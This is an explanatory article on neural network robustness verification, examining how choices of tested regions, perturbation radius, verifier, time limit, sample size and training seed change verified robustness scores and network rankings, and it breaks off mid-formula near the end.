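# How the choice of tested input regions affects verified robustness results

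## What a verified robustness result says, and about which inputs

Neural network verification is the branch of computer science in which researchers try to prove facts about what a trained neural network does. A neural network is a function with many numerical parameters, which a training procedure sets from data. It takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns another list, such as a score for each possible label. Testing checks the network's outputs on chosen inputs one at a time, while verification aims to prove that the output has a given property for every input in a set. The most studied property is robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change the network's decision.

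Interest in robustness grew after researchers discovered adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network err. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in guarantees, describes how researchers repeatedly proposed defences and showed that they withstood the known attacks, only for stronger attacks to break them. A proof of robustness rules out any successful attack on the inputs it covers. The people who run the experiment choose those inputs, and two reasonable choices can give the same network very different scores.

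### What goes into a verifier and what comes out

A verifier is a program that receives a network, an input region (a set of inputs) and a property that the output must have everywhere in that region. In practice it also receives a time limit. It returns one of three verdicts:

- Proved: the property holds at every point of the region.
- Violated: the verifier has found a counterexample, a particular input in the region at which the property fails. Anyone can check it by running the network.
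- Unknown: the verifier ran out of time or precision and found neither a proof nor a counterexample. The region stays unresolved.

For robustness, the usual region is a small neighbourhood of one input. Write f(x) for the list of scores that the network gives input x, and let its decision be the label with the highest score. The network is locally robust around the centre x with radius ε if

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, argmaxⱼ f(x′)ⱼ = argmaxⱼ f(x)ⱼ.

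The distance ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change in any single number of the input, so the region is a box with x in the middle. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, each image consists of 3,072 numbers, and a radius of 2/255 lets each number move up or down by up to two of the 255 brightness steps. Counting only images that an ordinary file can store, such a box can hold 5^3,072 of them, so no amount of testing can replace the proof.

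The formula requires only that the decision stay the same, whether or not it is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that a network that is confidently wrong at x may be provably and confidently wrong all around x. Many papers therefore put the true label on the right-hand side, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) do in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. A region then fails if the network misclassifies its centre.

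Unknown verdicts are common because exact answers are slow to compute. The verifier has to find the smallest lead that the winning label has over any rival anywhere in the region, and every known exact method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Verifiers therefore start with approximate bounds, which are faster to compute. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that takes two inputs between 0 and 1 and computes x₁ + x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂). The approximate calculation places the output between 0 and 3, but the true maximum is 2.

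Suppose the output must never exceed 2.2. This property holds, but a bound of 3 is too loose to prove it, and a search for a counterexample finds nothing because there is none. A verifier that stops here returns "unknown". One that continues can split the region in two. Where x₁ is at least x₂ the network computes 2x₁, and elsewhere it computes x₁ + x₂. Neither exceeds 2, which proves the property. However, each "max" operation whose behaviour the bounds don't determine can double the number of pieces. The larger networks that De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) analyse in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* contain hundreds of thousands of such operations. They note that verifiers routinely have to enforce timeouts at that size.

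### Inside the region and outside it

A proof of local robustness covers every point in its box, including the worst one, but gives no information about points just outside it. The network may change its decision at a distance of 1.01ε or keep the same decision out to 10ε.

The gaps between the boxes are large. In *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) measured how far each test image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with brightness from 0 to 1, lies from its nearest neighbour. The closest pair was 0.33 apart, so boxes of radius 0.1 around the test images do not touch, and a new digit from the same source will almost certainly fall outside all of them. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen write that designers would like robustness in all "relevant" regions. Nobody has formally defined "relevant", so the test set is used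 instead.

Global robustness is a guarantee over all inputs instead of a sample of neighbourhoods. It is much harder to prove, because the verifier must reason about every pair of nearby inputs. Athavale and colleagues report that earlier global methods could handle networks with at most 15 ReLU neurons, a common type. Their own method handles 500, and local verifiers handle thousands. For most networks of practical interest, verification can therefore cover only a sample of local regions.

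Even inside a verified region, a proof may not hold for the deployed program. Proofs usually concern an idealised network that calculates with exact real numbers, whereas the program uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation. In single precision, for example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0 instead of 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect such quirks and misbehave only on certain hardware or software, and every verifier they tested could be fooled this way. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) studied three ordinary, unaltered image classifiers and found false proofs only at radii of about two millionths or less. A search at the usual radii found none. After Murray altered the weights to magnify rounding errors, the same search refuted 24 of 9,549 proofs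 for a digit classifier and 7.9% of the proofs for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

Analysing the floating-point code itself would close the gap, but the tools are not yet good enough. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), the software verifier ESBMC in its basic setup correctly settled 162 of 912 problems and ran out of time or memory on the rest. So rounding is a serious concern where an attacker may have supplied the network, but probably a minor one when comparing two honestly trained networks at ordinary radii.

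### From verdicts to a score

One region makes for a thin result, so papers test many and report the verified share: the fraction of tested regions on which the verifier proved the property. Papers also call it certified robustness, or certified accuracy when the property includes the correct label. If a study tests N regions, of which P end in a proof and U stay unresolved, the verified share is P/N. The fraction on which the property really holds could be higher, since some or all of the unresolved regions may satisfy it. What the experiment establishes is therefore an interval:

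P/N ≤ fraction of tested regions where the property holds ≤ (P + U)/N.

Reporting both a lower and an upper bound on error is an old practice. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) did this for each network's error under attack. The gap between the bounds consisted of images on which the solver hit its time limit. For the largest CIFAR-10 network in that work, the gap was only 0.31% of images, small enough to ignore.

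It is sometimes larger. The figures below come from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on an annual contest between verifiers. Konstantin Kaulen trained a standard and a wider version of the same image classifier for each of three tasks. He then ran a leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. TinyImageNet is a harder collection with 200 classes. The last column adds the unresolved regions to the proved ones.

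| Images and radius | Network | Proved | Unresolved | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

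The intervals overlap in all three pairs, so the verdicts do not show which network is robust on more of the test images. In the first pair, the standard network leads by almost six points if only proofs count, but the wide network would lead by two if every unresolved region turned out to be robust.

Some papers leave out unresolved cases. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which checks whether small sub-networks reproduce a larger network's behaviour, computes its robustness statistics only on batches that the verifier settled within 45 seconds. Only 1% to 5% of batches timed out in the main experiments, so the omission cannot have changed the results much. But under the same rule, the shares for the first pair in the table become 70.7% for the standard network and 70.4% for the wide one. This reduces a six-point lead to a third of a point, even though the networks, images and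 proofs are the same. Leaving out unresolved cases assumes that they would have split like the resolved ones, and there is usually no evidence for that.

Results also depend on the verifier. Many studies use an incomplete verifier, which relies on approximate bounds and may fail to prove true properties however long it runs. When it fails, the share of inputs verified understates the network's robustness, by an amount that varies between networks. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) found that networks trained with one kind of approximation can score lower when evaluated with another. Rankings based on these scores therefore partly measure how well each network suits the verifier.

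### The choices behind a score

Every verified share depends on at least six decisions. Ladner and colleagues describe the benchmarks that research groups contributed to VNN-COMP 2026, which give an idea of how widely practice varies.

- Centres. Test images are the usual source, but often after filtering. For a benchmark of vision transformers, the α,β-CROWN team threw out images on which an attack succeeded and images that a simple method could already verify, then kept 100 per network at random. Kaulen picked ten regions for each of the six networks above, three of which had timed out in the full run. Unresolved regions thus made up 30% of the benchmark, against 5% of the 60,000 regions it came from.
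- Radius. For a fixed set of centres, the true share can only fall or stay level as the radius grows, because the larger box contains the smaller. A benchmark of road-sign classifiers used five radii, from 1 to 15 brightness steps. Some papers turn the question round and report each input's critical radius, the largest at which the decision provably stays the same.
- Shape. A box that lets every pixel vary is only one option. A benchmark on a large photograph classifier ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. Another used the images that a camera would record if it moved or turned slightly.
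- Number of regions. The road-sign benchmark had three images per network. With 100 randomly drawn regions and a true share of 60%, chance alone can shift the observed share by about ten points either way. With 10,000 regions the figure is about one point.
- Time limit. Some early proofs about a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks took days, and some never finished. The competition allowed 116 seconds for each, so that the whole set would fit into six hours.
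- Rule for combining verdicts. Unresolved regions can count as failures, widen an interval or disappear. The competition has a different rule again: ten points for a correct proof, ten for a correct counterexample and a 150-point penalty for a wrong answer.

The competition's filters and scoring rule are suitable for ranking verifiers. The scores do not measure the network's robustness, since a verifier can earn full marks on a network that is fragile everywhere. The share of images verified as robust in a set selected for difficulty also does not estimate the share over the test set, let alone over the images the network will process in use.

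### Agents, and two policies on a line

Researchers verifying an image classifier can use the images in a test set as the default centres of their input regions, but they have no such default for an agent. An agent repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings and chooses an action, which helps to determine the next state. Its policy is the function that turns the observed state into an action, often a neural network that developers have trained by rewarding good outcomes. Researchers judge a trained policy by comparing it with a baseline, such as a classical controller, a hand-written rule, a network trained in the standard way or an agent that acts at random.

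A verifier can handle a single decision by a policy in the same way as a single classification. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot that steers by laser distance readings and can go forward, left or right. The centre is the reading when an obstacle stands directly ahead, the radius allows for sensor noise, and the required property is that "forward" never gets the top score. This is step-wise verification, which proves a property of one decision, whereas closed-loop verification would also follow the decision's consequences. The survey also points out that a policy shapes the states it encounters. Two policies in the same environment may encounter quite different states, so it is unclear which policy's states should supply the centres when comparing them.

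An invented example shows how much the choice of regions can affect the result. The state is a single number between −1 and 1, and the two actions are left and right. The trained policy goes left below 0 and right above it, while the baseline switches at 0.5. A region of radius 0.1 around a centre c runs from c − 0.1 to c + 0.1, and it is verified if the policy doesn't switch actions within it. Verification therefore fails for the trained policy at centres between −0.1 and 0.1, and for the baseline at centres between 0.4 and 0.6. Both intervals have length 0.2. If the centres are spread evenly over some range, the verified share is 1 minus the fraction of that range where verification fails.

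| Range of the centres | Trained policy | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 90% | 90% |
| −0.2 to 0.2 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 100% | 50% |

All three rows are correct. They compare the same policies, with no unresolved regions, sampling error or weakness in the verifier. A paper could report that training had halved the system's robustness by printing only the second row, or that it had doubled it by printing only the third. Changing the radius also changes the result. With centres between −0.2 and 0.2, a radius of 0.05 raises the trained policy's result to 75% and a radius of 0.2 lowers it to zero, while the baseline stays at 100%.

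The first row is fair only if states across the whole range matter equally. If the system spends nearly all its time near 0, the second row better describes it in operation.

A higher share also does not mean a better policy. Suppose the right place to switch is 0. The baseline then takes the wrong action everywhere between 0 and 0.5, yet it scores 100% around 0 because its action does not change there. A policy that went left in every state would score 100% in every row.

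## Image classifiers: how the chosen perturbation size changes the ranking

Researchers who compare image classifiers usually choose one perturbation radius, run a verifier on the same images for each network and report the share of images verified as robust. A larger radius lowers this share much more for some networks than for others, so the network with the highest share at a small radius can rank well below others at a larger one.

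In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) found that two MNIST digit classifiers that verification researchers have used for years swapped rank when the perturbation radius increased. The smaller network, net, has about 670,000 parameters, and the larger, relu_4_1024, has 2.9 million. At a radius of 0.012, net was provably robust on 100% of the training images it classified correctly, and relu_4_1024 on 93%. At a radius of 0.04, the figures were 49% for net and 66% for relu_4_1024.

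### Searching for the critical radius

To see the whole decline, Bosman and colleagues looked for each image's critical radius, the largest radius at which the image is provably robust. They used a list of 200 radii, from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002. A proof of robustness at one radius also holds at every smaller radius, and a counterexample at one radius is also a counterexample at every larger one. An ordinary binary search can therefore test the middle radius, discard the half of the list that the result settles, and repeat with the rest. It needs at most eight calls to the verifier if every call returns a proof or a counterexample.

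Each verification call had a one-hour limit, and some ran out of time. A call that times out doesn't show which half of the remaining radii to discard. The team therefore used k-binary search, which runs k calls at once at different radii. With k = 2, the two radii divide the remaining list into three parts. If the call at the larger radius finds a proof first, the program cancels the other call, because the proof also covers the smaller radius. The search took about 12 calls per image on average.

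Suppose the verifier finds a proof at 0.003 and a counterexample at 0.005. The search records 0.003, and the true critical radius lies between the two. If the verifier times out at radii between a proof and a counterexample, the search still records the largest radius with a proof, so any error is an underestimate. Such timeouts occurred for only 61 of 2,301 combinations of image and network in the main experiment.

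The list of critical radii then gives the verified share at any radius on the grid:

share at ε = (number of images with critical radius at least ε) / (number of images).

The share of images verified at one ε does not show how a network performs at larger ε. Two networks may both score 90% at ε = 0.012, even though verification fails for most images at 0.015 on one and succeeds for most up to 0.1 on the other.

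### Two curves that cross

An invented example shows how crossing works. Suppose the critical radii of networks A and B both follow a log-normal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Two numbers describe such a distribution: the median m and the spread s of the logarithms. The share at radius ε is

1 − Φ((ln ε − ln m) / s),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. Let A have median 0.020 and spread 0.2, and let B have median 0.018 and spread 0.8.

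| Radius | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 99.97% | 76.9% |
| 0.015 | 92.5% | 59.0% |
| 0.020 | 50.0% | 44.8% |
| 0.030 | 2.1% | 26.2% |
| 0.040 | 0.03% | 15.9% |

The medians are close, but A's radii are clustered together, while B has many images with small radii and many with large ones. A's score is 23 points higher than B's at 0.01 but near zero at 0.04. The curves cross at about 0.0207, where both networks score 43%. Two log-normal curves cross exactly once if their spreads differ, though possibly at a radius too small or too large to matter, and never cross if only their medians differ.

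The real pair has the same pattern. On the training images, the smaller network had a lowest critical radius of 0.013 and a mean of 0.042, while the larger network had a lowest of 0.005 and a mean of 0.073. This pattern does not hold for every pair. The larger network beat the weakest of the twelve networks at every radius, but it led net_256x6 only below about 0.06 and trailed it from about 0.08.

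Those figures come from fewer than 100 images per network. *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions* (Bosman, Münz and colleagues, 2024) measured the same two networks on about 1,000 images. At a radius of 0.012, the smaller network scored 94.8% and the larger 93.9%, a difference that chance could easily produce. At 0.04, they scored 40.4% and 71.9%. The smaller network's lead at 0.012 fell from seven points in the first sample to about one, and its deficit at 0.04 grew from 17 points to more than 31.

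Whether the order reverses depends on how misclassified images are counted. Both studies exclude them, so each network is tested only on the images it classifies correctly. The larger network misclassified about 7% of the 1,000 images, and the smaller one between 0.4% and 2.5%, depending on whether the images came from the training or the test set. If those images count as failures, the smaller network is roughly five to seven points ahead at a perturbation size of 0.012 and still far behind at 0.04.

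### What 100 images can establish

Bosman and colleagues began with 12 fully connected networks trained in the standard way on MNIST. In a fully connected network, every neuron receives the output of every neuron in the previous layer. For each network, they used the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images, excluding any that the network misclassified, which left between 76 and 100 images from each set.

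They then used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the critical radii follow a log-normal distribution. The test measures the largest vertical distance between two cumulative curves, here the measured one and the log-normal one, and rejects the match if that distance is too large to be due to chance. At the usual 5% level, it did not reject a log-normal distribution for 11 of the 12 networks. If the critical radii were log-normal in general, a researcher could measure a few dozen images, fit the distribution's two parameters and calculate the share at any radius.

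When the sample is small, failing to reject a distribution is weak evidence that it fits. For five of the networks, the team also measured 400 further training images, and the test then rejected the log-normal distribution. They attributed this to the test, which they consider too strict for large samples of values on a grid. A simpler explanation is that the radii are only roughly log-normal, and 400 images are enough to reveal the difference. A rough fit may be adequate near the median, but it is riskier at small radii, where the share depends on a handful of fragile images.

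The comparison between training and test images also came out differently with a larger sample. With up to 100 images of each kind, Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference for any of the 12 networks and concluded that the training set is enough to judge a network's robustness. With about 1,000 of each, Bosman, Münz and colleagues found a significant difference for one of their three networks, the smaller one in the crossing pair. This network's lowest critical radius had already differed in the first sample, at 0.013 on training images and 0.005 on test images, so its perfect score at 0.012 held only for the training images.

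### Robustly trained networks are harder to measure

The log-normal shape seems to be a feature of small, fully connected digit classifiers with standard training. Bosman and colleagues also studied convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, and two more datasets, CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs. For these they compared standard training with adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that developers alter during training to fool it.

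The two convolutional MNIST networks with standard training failed the log-normal test. Seven of the eight adversarially trained MNIST networks failed it on test images. Across all three datasets, nine of the 17 adversarially trained networks to which the test applied failed. The four passes on CIFAR-10 are weak evidence, since each is based on only 17 to 25 images because the verifier could not handle the others.

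Computing time was the obstacle throughout. Verifying the 12 simple networks took 8,132 hours of processor time, about three and a half hours per image. Adversarial training made verification harder. For one small MNIST network, it raised the number of timeouts from 3 to 209 with one attack method and to 178 with another. On a fully connected CIFAR-10 network trained with the second method, the verifier returned no verdict at any radius for 62% of the test images. The team excluded the CIFAR-10 networks from further analysis.

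Timeouts also make comparisons less precise, and the effect varies between networks. For a small convolutional MNIST network with standard training, the average critical radius that the search could prove was 0.138, and the nearest counterexample was 0.012 further out on average. For an adversarially trained version, the figures were 0.159 and 0.037. The true average could therefore be from 0.138 to 0.150 for the first network and from 0.159 to 0.196 for the second, so adversarial training improved it by between 0.009 and 0.058. A ranking based only on proved radii uses the lowest possible average for the adversarially trained network.

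### Differences between classes

A single curve for all images also hides differences between classes. Bosman, Münz and colleagues drew 100 training and 100 test images of each digit and compared the critical radii digit by digit. For relu_4_1024, the larger of the two networks whose curves cross, the distributions differed significantly for 36 of the 45 pairs of digits on both training and test images, while chance alone would produce about two. They also found that one network could be more robust than another on one digit and less robust on a different digit. Changing the mix of classes among the tested images can therefore change a network's score, and in some cases the ranking, even at the same radius.

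The results also depend on the property being verified. Robustness is usually defined to treat all wrong labels alike, but some mistakes are worse than others. In the study's example, misreading a 130 km/h speed limit sign as a stop sign could be dangerous, whereas reading it as 120 km/h would do little harm. The team measured the critical radius separately for each wrong label on images of the digit 9. In many cases, the distributions of this radius differed significantly between wrong labels, and for the same wrong label they differed between networks.

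Which images are least robust also varies between networks. Bosman and colleagues ranked the images by critical radius on each of their 12 networks and compared the rankings. The average correlation between two networks was 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images. Between net and relu_4_1024, it was only 0.18 and 0.13. This is a reason to distrust benchmarks in which images are filtered by difficulty. An image that is hard for one network may be easy for another, so a filter based on one network's results can bias the comparison.

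### One radius, one number or the whole curve

There are good reasons to use a single fixed radius. It takes one verifier call per image, while searching for the critical radius takes about twelve. It also avoids many of the slowest calls, because the search closes in on the radii where verifiers time out most. Results from different papers are easier to compare if they all use the same radius. Sometimes the application also determines which radii matter. If a camera's noise never changes a pixel by more than two brightness steps, a network's behaviour at ten steps is irrelevant to that noise, as is any change in ranking there.

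Most papers have no such measurement. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König, Bosman and colleagues, 2024) uses 0.012 as its main radius because it is larger than 1/255, the smallest in the literature, and close to values that others had chosen. A radius chosen by convention is fine for comparing results but gives little basis for choosing which network to deploy. Testing three or four radii would reveal many changes in ranking with perhaps a third of the computation of a full search. The paper later tests nine, from 0.004 to 0.04.

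Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Margin*, propose still reporting a single number, but fixing the tolerated failure rate σ instead of the radius. The robustness margin is the largest radius at which a share of 1 − σ of correctly classified images is still robust. With σ = 0.05, 5% of these images have a critical radius below the margin. In the invented example, A has a margin of 0.0144 and B has 0.0048, so A ranks first, whereas the mean critical radius would put B first. Kielhöfer and colleagues argue that engineers already know how to set an acceptable failure rate, while choosing ε takes expertise in verification.

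The margin also comes with a confidence interval. One method sorts the measured critical radii and uses two of them as the interval's endpoints. With 100 images and σ = 0.05, the 95% interval runs from the second-smallest value to the eleventh-smallest. If the intervals of two networks overlap, the researcher measures more images. In tests on three MNIST networks, this method needed at least 200 images to identify the more robust network reliably. A second method, which assumes that the radii follow a log-normal distribution, needed about 100. Many adversarially trained networks failed the log-normal test, so this reduction may not apply to them.

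A single number still discards most of the curve. Kielhöfer and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking may change with σ. In their data, net and relu_4_1024 were equally robust at σ = 0.05, although they were 31 points apart at a radius of 0.04. That gap doesn't affect the margin, which depends only on the most fragile images. Someone building a safety-critical system may want a measure that focuses on those images, but the tie also depends on leaving out misclassified images. relu_4_1024 misclassified more than 5% of the images. If each of those counted as a critical radius of zero, its margin would be zero.

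It is therefore reasonable to use a fixed radius when the application specifies one, and a margin when the application specifies a failure rate. Neither is enough to support a general claim that one network is more robust than another, so a paper making that claim should show the curves.

### The verifier and its time limit

The results so far measure robustness by what a verifier can prove, but different verifiers prove different regions robust. König and colleagues collected 79 networks from the literature, 41 for MNIST and 38 for CIFAR-10, and posed 100 robustness queries for each. They ran eight verifiers with default settings and a limit of one hour per query. All eight are complete, meaning that each would eventually settle any query it supports, given unlimited time and memory. For networks built from ReLU neurons, the table shows how many of the 2,500 regions tested for each dataset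 each verifier proved robust at radius 0.012.

| Verifier | Runs on | MNIST regions proved | CIFAR-10 regions proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | graphics card | 2,143 | 61 |
| MN-BaB | graphics card | 2,025 | 16 |
| nnenum | processor | 1,686 | 26 |
| VeriNet | processor | 1,675 | 20 |
| BaDNB | graphics card | 1,072 | 86 |
| Marabou | processor | 995 | 6 |
| Neurify | processor | 748 | 20 |
| BaBSB | processor | 161 | 0 |

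With the same MNIST networks, images and radius, the share of regions verified ranged from 6% to 86% depending on the verifier. No verifier was best on both datasets. BaDNB verified half as many regions as β-CROWN on MNIST, but more than any other verifier on CIFAR-10.

Many proofs are missing for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the region. BaDNB left 1,312 MNIST queries unsettled, all because of program errors, often on a network structure it did not support. Of the 253 that β-CROWN left, only two were timeouts. Neurify could not read images in the three-dimensional format that some networks expect. Such problems can affect every query for a network. If a paper then counts unresolved regions as failures, that network scores zero however robust it is.

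The time limit mattered much less in this benchmark. To compare the tools at equal cost, König and colleagues cut the limit for the graphics-card verifiers from an hour to about 77 seconds. On the MNIST networks, β-CROWN then settled 2,245 queries instead of 2,247, and MN-BaB 2,083 instead of 2,103. The largest drop on ReLU networks was BaDNB's on CIFAR-10, from 2,332 to 2,217. These counts include counterexamples, which are often quick to find, and most CIFAR-10 regions in the benchmark were not robust. The time limit probably matters more for networks with robust training and for radii near the critical one, where most of Bosman and colleagues' timeouts occurred.

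The best verifier can also change with the radius. On MNIST, Marabou trailed most other CPU-based tools at small radii but matched or beat them at large ones. Across all nine radii, it found 61% of the MNIST proofs that only one of the eight verifiers could find. A researcher who picks a tool because it does well at 0.004 and then uses it up to 0.04 may therefore report verified robustness that falls too steeply as the radius grows.

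Running several verifiers reduces the problem, because a valid proof counts whichever verifier finds it. Together, the three GPU verifiers settled 2,308 of the 2,500 MNIST queries, 61 more than β-CROWN alone. A comparison of two networks should use the same verifiers and time limit for both, and should list errors separately from timeouts, since a longer time limit won't fix an error such as an unsupported file format.

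## Digit and Mars images: how the sampled inputs and the training seed move the score

Even when the radius, verifier and time limit are fixed, the verified share can vary with the choice of test images and the training seed. The seed is the number that determines the random choices in training, such as the network's starting parameters and the order of the training images. Changing it produces a different network from the same training procedure. Developers often ignore this difference because it barely changes accuracy, but it can change verified robustness a great deal.

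### Ten networks from one recipe

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten classifiers to recognise MNIST digits and ten to detect frost in satellite images of Mars. The Mars images come from a collection of about 30,000 labelled tiles that Wronkiewicz announced in *ML-ready Dataset for Identification of Frost in Martian HiRISE Images*. Le and Cao converted the images to greyscale and shrank them to 28 by 28 pixels, the size of an MNIST digit.

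The ten networks in each group had the same four-layer architecture and training settings but different seeds. To compare networks of similar quality, Le and Cao stopped training each one when its test accuracy reached 99.4% for the digits or 84% for Mars. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images at several radii, with a limit of five minutes per region. The score counts only proofs, and Le and Cao do not report timeouts separately, so some of the differences between seeds may come from how hard the networks are to verify.

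| Images | Radius | Mean verified share | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 points |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points |
| Mars | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 points |
| Mars | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 points |
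| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

On MNIST at a radius of 0.007, a network one standard deviation above the mean verifies on about 83 of the 100 images, and a network one standard deviation below verifies on about 25. Across the same ten networks, accuracy has a standard deviation of only 0.057 points. For the Mars networks, accuracy varies by 0.198 points and the verified share by 4.9 to 11.8 points.

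### Why the spread depends on the radius

A small shift in the images' critical radii could produce the large spread in the MNIST scores. Between radii of 0.006 and 0.008, the mean share falls by 59 points, or about 30 points for every 0.001. If a seed made every image's critical radius 0.001 larger, the score at 0.007 would rise by about 30 points. The standard deviation of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to a shift of roughly 0.001, or 14% of the 0.007 radius.

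The same calculation for Mars gives almost the same answer. Near a radius of 0.0007, the mean falls by about 7 points for every 0.0001, so a standard deviation of 6.3 points corresponds to a shift of about 0.00009, or 13% of the radius. This estimate is rough because it assumes that a seed shifts every image's critical radius by the same amount. But it suggests that the seed matters about equally for the two groups of networks, and that the MNIST scores vary more because the digits' critical radii lie closer together, so a small shift moves many of them past the tested radius.

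All ten networks would score near 100% at a small enough radius and near zero at a large enough one, so the spread would be close to zero in both cases. Le and Cao deliberately chose radii at which the mean falls from high to low, where differences between seeds show up most. The variation between seeds at one radius therefore gives little idea of the variation at another.

### Published gains and seed variance

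Le and Cao compared these deviations with the gains claimed in 11 papers on improving verified robustness, published from 2019 to 2026. The largest gain in each paper ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points, and none of the papers reported confidence intervals. All 11 of these gains are smaller than the largest deviation on either dataset, so Le and Cao consider such results unconvincing.

They also tested whether ten networks could plausibly vary this much if the training recipe's true standard deviation were no larger than the published gains. For MNIST they could not, since even a standard deviation equal to the largest gain would produce such a spread with a probability below one in a trillion. For Mars the probability is 4.6% if the standard deviation equals the second-largest gain, 8.5 points, and 17% if it equals the largest.

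The Mars result is weaker than it looks because the test uses the largest of six deviations, one for each radius. At the other five radii the deviation is at most 6.3 points, and five of the 11 gains are larger than that. A standard correction for picking the largest of six raises the 4.6% to about 27%.

A bigger problem is that Le and Cao trained their networks for accuracy alone. Many of the surveyed papers use certified training, which also rewards the network for having provable bounds. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) ran six such methods in five settings covering MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, with three seeds per combination. The standard deviation of the verified share ranged from 0.03 to 0.68 points across the 30 combinations.

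Two of those methods, CROWN-IBP and SABR, come from papers in Le and Cao's survey, which lists their gains as 9.85 and 7.26 points. In Mao and colleagues' runs, neither method had a deviation above 0.62 points. Three seeds give a poor estimate of a single deviation, but 30 small deviations in a row are unlikely to be due to chance. Certified training plausibly reduces the spread because it pushes every network towards provable robustness at a chosen radius, whereas ordinary training leaves robustness largely to chance. Neither paper tests this explanation.

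Le and Cao's figures therefore show that comparisons involving networks with ordinary training, which many papers use as the baseline, need several seeds, but not that the surveyed gains are noise. The experiment is also small, with one architecture and tiny images. With only ten seeds, the standard deviation of 28.9 points is itself uncertain. If the scores are normally distributed, its 95% interval runs from about 20 to 53 points. Even 20 points would be much larger than most published gains if the compared networks varied that much.

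In certified training, seeds matter when the gains are small. In published results on MNIST at a radius of 0.3, the TAPS method leads the older IBP by 0.52 points. When Mao and colleagues gave both methods the same tuning and verifier, TAPS averaged 93.90% over three seeds and IBP averaged 93.82%, with standard deviations of about 0.1. The remaining lead of 0.08 points is smaller than the variation between seeds.

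A published score can also come from a lucky seed without anyone intending it. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), a comparison of certified training methods, initially used one seed per result. The researchers then repeated IBP training with ten seeds, and for both of their MNIST networks, the result in the main comparison was the best of the ten. They had expected this because they had tuned the other training settings on that seed. Even a correction of two standard deviations did not change their main conclusions. Readers usually cannot check for this effect because, as Kaulen and colleagues note, most papers on certified training do not disclose what they tuned for or how.

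### Do lucky seeds stay lucky?

If one of the ten networks does especially well on the test images, its lead could reflect a real difference between the networks or just the particular images in the sample. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, devised a way to separate these explanations for accuracy. He trained 60,000 networks for each of four training lengths, split the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images into odd- and even-numbered halves, and checked whether networks that did well on one half also did well on the other.

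With the longest training, luck hardly carried over. The top quarter of networks on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second. Jordan found that the networks' errors behaved almost like independent coin flips, with a different probability of error for each image. If image i has error probability eᵢ, this model predicts that the variance of test error between seeds is

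(1/n²) Σ eᵢ(1 − eᵢ).

The predicted standard deviation was 0.145 points, and the measured one was 0.149. So when two fully trained networks from one recipe differ in test accuracy, almost all of the difference is due to the finite test set. After short training, however, the networks did differ in quality.

Le and Cao ran the same kind of test on verified robustness, splitting the images into the first 50 and the other 50. On MNIST, the correlation between the halves was at least 96.6% at every radius. Seeds that made a network robust on one half also made it robust on the other, so the large MNIST spread reflects real differences between networks, and adding test images would not remove it. On Mars, the correlations ranged from 31.1% to 83.4%. They concluded that whether a lucky seed stays lucky on other images depends heavily on the dataset.

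That conclusion does not allow for the small number of images. Think of each network's share on one half as the sum of a seed effect, which is the same for both halves, and luck on the particular images, which is independent between them. The expected correlation is then

r = V(seed) / (V(seed) + V(images)),

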